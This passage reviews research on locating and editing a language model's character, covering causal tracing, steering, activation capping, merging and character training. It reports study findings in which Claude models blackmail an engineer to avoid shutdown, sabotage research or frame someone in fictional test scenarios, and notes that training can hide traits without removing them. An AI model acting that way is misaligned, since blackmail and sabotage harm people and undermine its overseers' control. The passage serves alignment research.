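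In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. But ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so at those layers there was little variation for tracing to predict.

In other experiments, Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noised prompts as the tracing, a task with little practical use. Erasing a fact is the closest of the five to removing a trait, and tracing hardly helped there. The main results were similar in a second model and on a second set of facts, though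 all the tests used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large change in one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose the stream favors "Spain" over "Sweden" by 4 units, of which layer 5 supplies 3 and layer 15 supplies 1. Tracing would point to layer 5. But if an engineer edits layer 15 so that it supplies −6, the total becomes 3 − 6 = −3, and the model answers "Sweden" even though layer 5 still holds the original fact.

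Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation but find it puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream should matter.

More recent work also suggests that models recall facts through several routes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model answer a factual question incorrectly usually requires altering many neurons. Most of those neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so researchers can still read how the model recalls it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model names the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it names the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so deleting it to change one of these facts could affect the other.

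The result also weakens claims about location that rest on a successful edit, since edits elsewhere might have worked just as well. Researchers still learned something about the network from causal tracing, which drew their attention to the last token of the subject's name. ROME does work better on average when it edits the model's processing of that token.

### Does the warning apply to traits?

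Editing a fact requires changing the answer to one question and its paraphrases, while editing a trait requires changing replies across many situations. Some of those situations may trigger the trait through different parts of the network, so an override in the wrong place might fail more often for traits than for facts.

The evidence is mixed on whether locating a trait shows where to edit it. *Steering at the Source* found that steering worked best at the layers where the persona direction turned sharply. But in the map of 53 traits, layer 20 was most often the best place to steer Qwen3-8B. Perhaps some layers are good places to intervene whatever the trait, much as the choice of layer mattered more than the tracing effect when editing facts.

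The regression that Hase and colleagues used could separate these explanations. For each of the 53 traits, researchers would measure how much each layer contributes to the trait's direction and how well steering works at that layer. They would then test whether the contribution predicts steering success after accounting for the fact that steering works better at some layers whatever the trait.

Finding a feature that clearly represents a concept isn't enough to predict what editing it will do. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that both activate on the word "green" and look almost identical in the usual descriptions. When a model answers that grass is green, inhibiting the first feature changes the answer to "red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature feeds into others that produce color codes. When the model gives the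 code for green, inhibiting this second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

The same problem arose with something closer to a trait. The researchers found several features related to desperation and steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with each one in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one feature made it blackmail the person. That feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

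Anthropic then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer the model. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups. Each group had three to five similar features, one of which steered the model. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature, and 0.355 when given information about the features' direct effects on output tokens and their downstream connections. Ten groups is a small sample, and the better score is still far from 0, but the result suggests that an engineer needs to know what a trait feature feeds into as well as what activates it.

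### Steering and capping activations

Someone who only wants to change a model's character may not need to edit the components that normally produce it. Steering only requires a direction that changes the character, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Engineers can steer the residual stream, a few attention heads or selected neurons, though with neuron edits the model loses some factual recall and mathematical ability.

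Big Five steering is one of the stronger examples. Blas and colleagues found that combining a steering vector with a personality prompt improved trait expression by 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt alone in 13 of 14 models. Part of their success may come from scaling each vector so that one unit of strength equals half the distance between the average activations for a trait and its opposite. If those averages are 8,000 units apart at some layer, a strength of 1 moves the activation by 4,000 units, far outside the range of a search over raw strengths from 0.4 to 1.5.

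The steering vectors also changed traits they weren't aimed at. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The correlations that steering introduced did not follow this grouping, so an engineer can't use human psychology to predict the side effects.

Ordinary steering also pushes on every token, including those where the model is already behaving as intended. Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, activation capping, to keep a model near its default character. It sets a minimum τ for the activation's projection onto the Assistant axis v, which has length 1 here:

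h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto v. If it is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the update adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and τ = 5. The projection of h onto v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is 3 below τ, so the update adds 3v. The new activation is (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5. An activation with a projection of 7 would not change, whereas ordinary steering by 3v would raise its projection to 10.

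To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from role-played characters. Capping at the 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability. They report that the Assistant's average response also lies near this percentile. This is surprising because the Assistant should project higher than most role-played characters, so anyone reusing the setting should check how the percentiles were counted. A cap near the Assistant's average would also alter many of its ordinary replies, not just those in which it has drifted.

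The researchers tested capping on the same kind of persona-based prompts they had used to test steering. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works.

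A 60% reduction in the rates that Lu and colleagues measured without capping would still leave 26% to 35% of replies harmful, far more than when the same kinds of request are made without a persona.

Capping also made long conversations more stable. Lu and colleagues took several conversations in which a model had drifted and replayed the same user messages with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged a user who believed they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. In another conversation, it still offered emotional support to an isolated user but also suggested turning to other people. A replay can't show how a real user would have responded to the new replies.

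A cap seems most likely to do harm in fiction and role-play, which none of the four ability tests involved. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, so a cap would restrain both.

Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. If one layer were responsible for moving the model away from the Assistant, a cap just after it should have worked. More likely, many layers contribute. For example, a cap at layer 46 might raise the projection to 5, but layer 47 might then subtract 2, and a second cap would have to restore it. The intervention therefore depends on a direction at each layer, but the Assistant character doesn't seem to come from one place in the network.

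### Changing the weights without retraining

Steering and capping change a model's character only while someone applies them, so anyone who runs the same model file without them gets the original character. To make a lasting change, an engineer has to alter the weights.

One option is model merging, which researchers at the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing applied to personality. They fine-tune a copy of a model to show a trait and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The result is a personality vector δ, which they can add to a model at any strength λ:

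δ = W_trait − W_original

W ← W + λδ

Despite its name, δ is very different from a persona vector. It has one number for every weight that fine-tuning can change, while a persona vector has one for each coordinate of the residual stream, typically a few thousand.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.58 in a copy trained to be extraverted and 0.46 in a copy trained to be agreeable. The copies differ from the original by 0.08 and −0.04. To merge them at half strength, an engineer adds half of each difference to the original weight, which gives 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52. Doing this for every weight produces a model with some of each trait, without training on the two together.

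Merging doesn't require knowing where a trait is located, because it copies every change that fine-tuning made. But it does assume that the changes for different traits can be added without interfering with each other. Hunter and colleagues found a shared drift in fine-tuned models, so merging two traits could add that drift twice. Subtracting a copy of the original model fine-tuned on neutral replies, rather than the original itself, might remove much of the drift.

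Trait directions can also guide fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, proposed preventative steering, in which researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during training. This can keep the weights from learning the trait. Suppose the training examples are easiest to predict when activations have a projection of 5 along a sycophancy vector, and the model's projection starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied the missing 4. If the researchers add those 4 units themselves, training has no error left to correct. When they stop adding the vector after training, the projection returns to 1.

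In an experiment on emergent misalignment, Nadaf removed persona directions during harmful fine-tuning. This worked much better than removing them afterwards, which suggests that a direction can be more useful for preventing a character change than for reversing one.

Both methods assume that training would otherwise change the trait through the chosen direction. If a second direction can produce the same trait, as seems to be the case in OLMo-3, training could change the trait through that one instead.

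### Training a broader character

Developers mostly shape a model's character by training it on examples, without using a map of its internals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this on older Claude models. Its main tests place the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

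The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaves well. The rate fell only to 15%, although this should have been the easiest kind of lesson to transfer. Training on newly generated responses in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning worked far better. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical problem and the model gives careful advice.

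| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

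A low score on these tests doesn't mean the model's character has improved in general. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

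The trait vectors in earlier studies suggest one reason why narrow training might generalize less than broader training. If a network already has a direction for acting ethically, narrow examples might only teach it to activate that direction in dilemmas that look like the training data, while broader training might teach it to do so in more situations. Researchers could test this by comparing activations after each kind of training, in both familiar and unfamiliar dilemmas.

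Persona also seems to affect behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of the sabotage scenarios when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when the AI has another name, the model treats the scenario as a dramatic story and defaults to how AIs behave in fiction. If they are right, the model's good behavior is tied partly to the Claude character, which fits the finding that trait directions change with the persona.

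They therefore also tried to change what the model expects of AI characters in general. Before teaching it to chat, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits survived later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so it is a weaker test of durability than long training on something unrelated, such as coding.

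Even training of this kind often falls short. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into components and describing how they interact, but it now gives more attention to practical problems, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

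Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which may have discouraged narrow fixes. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

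Training can also hide something without removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. With most of the methods they tested, the knowledge still appeared to be there. A model trained out of a bad trait might likewise keep the means to produce it. In OLMo-3, for example, post-training weakened the effect of the evil vector but left the direction in place. Behavioral tests alone could miss this, so knowing a trait's direction may be most useful for checking what training has done.

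Locating a trait's cause in the training process may also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A developer who knew those pressures could change the training tasks or rewards without knowing which parts of the network carry the trait.

### Comparing the methods

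The effect sizes in the table come from different tests and models, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Size of effect | Side effects | Whether it lasts | What it assumes about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five steering | Activations at one layer | Beats prompting by 3.6% to 16.4% in 11 of 14 models | Other traits change too | Only while in use | One direction can control the trait |
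| Activation capping | Activations at 8 or 16 layers, when they fall below a minimum | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to persona-based prompts | No overall loss on four ability tests; effect on fiction unknown | Only while in use | The default character has a direction at each layer |
| Model merging | Potentially all weights | Adjustable through λ | May add general drift from fine-tuning | Yes, in the new weights | No particular place, but weight changes must combine well |
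| Removing persona directions during fine-tuning | Activations during training, and so the final weights | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0% | The model fails to learn the narrow task | Yes, after the removal stops | Training needs these directions to change the character |
| Training on similar dilemmas | Weights | Unethical choices fall from 22% to 15%, or to 3% with ethical reasoning | Can hide problems that remain elsewhere | Yes, but mainly in familiar situations | None |
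| Training on ethical advice | Weights | Unethical choices fall from 22% to about 1% | None reported on the broader audits | Yes, and it carries over to other situations | None |
| Training on documents and stories | Weights, before chat training | Blackmail falls from 65% to 19% | The model still describes its own beliefs and Claude's differently | Survives reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness | None, though it relies on characters learned in pretraining |
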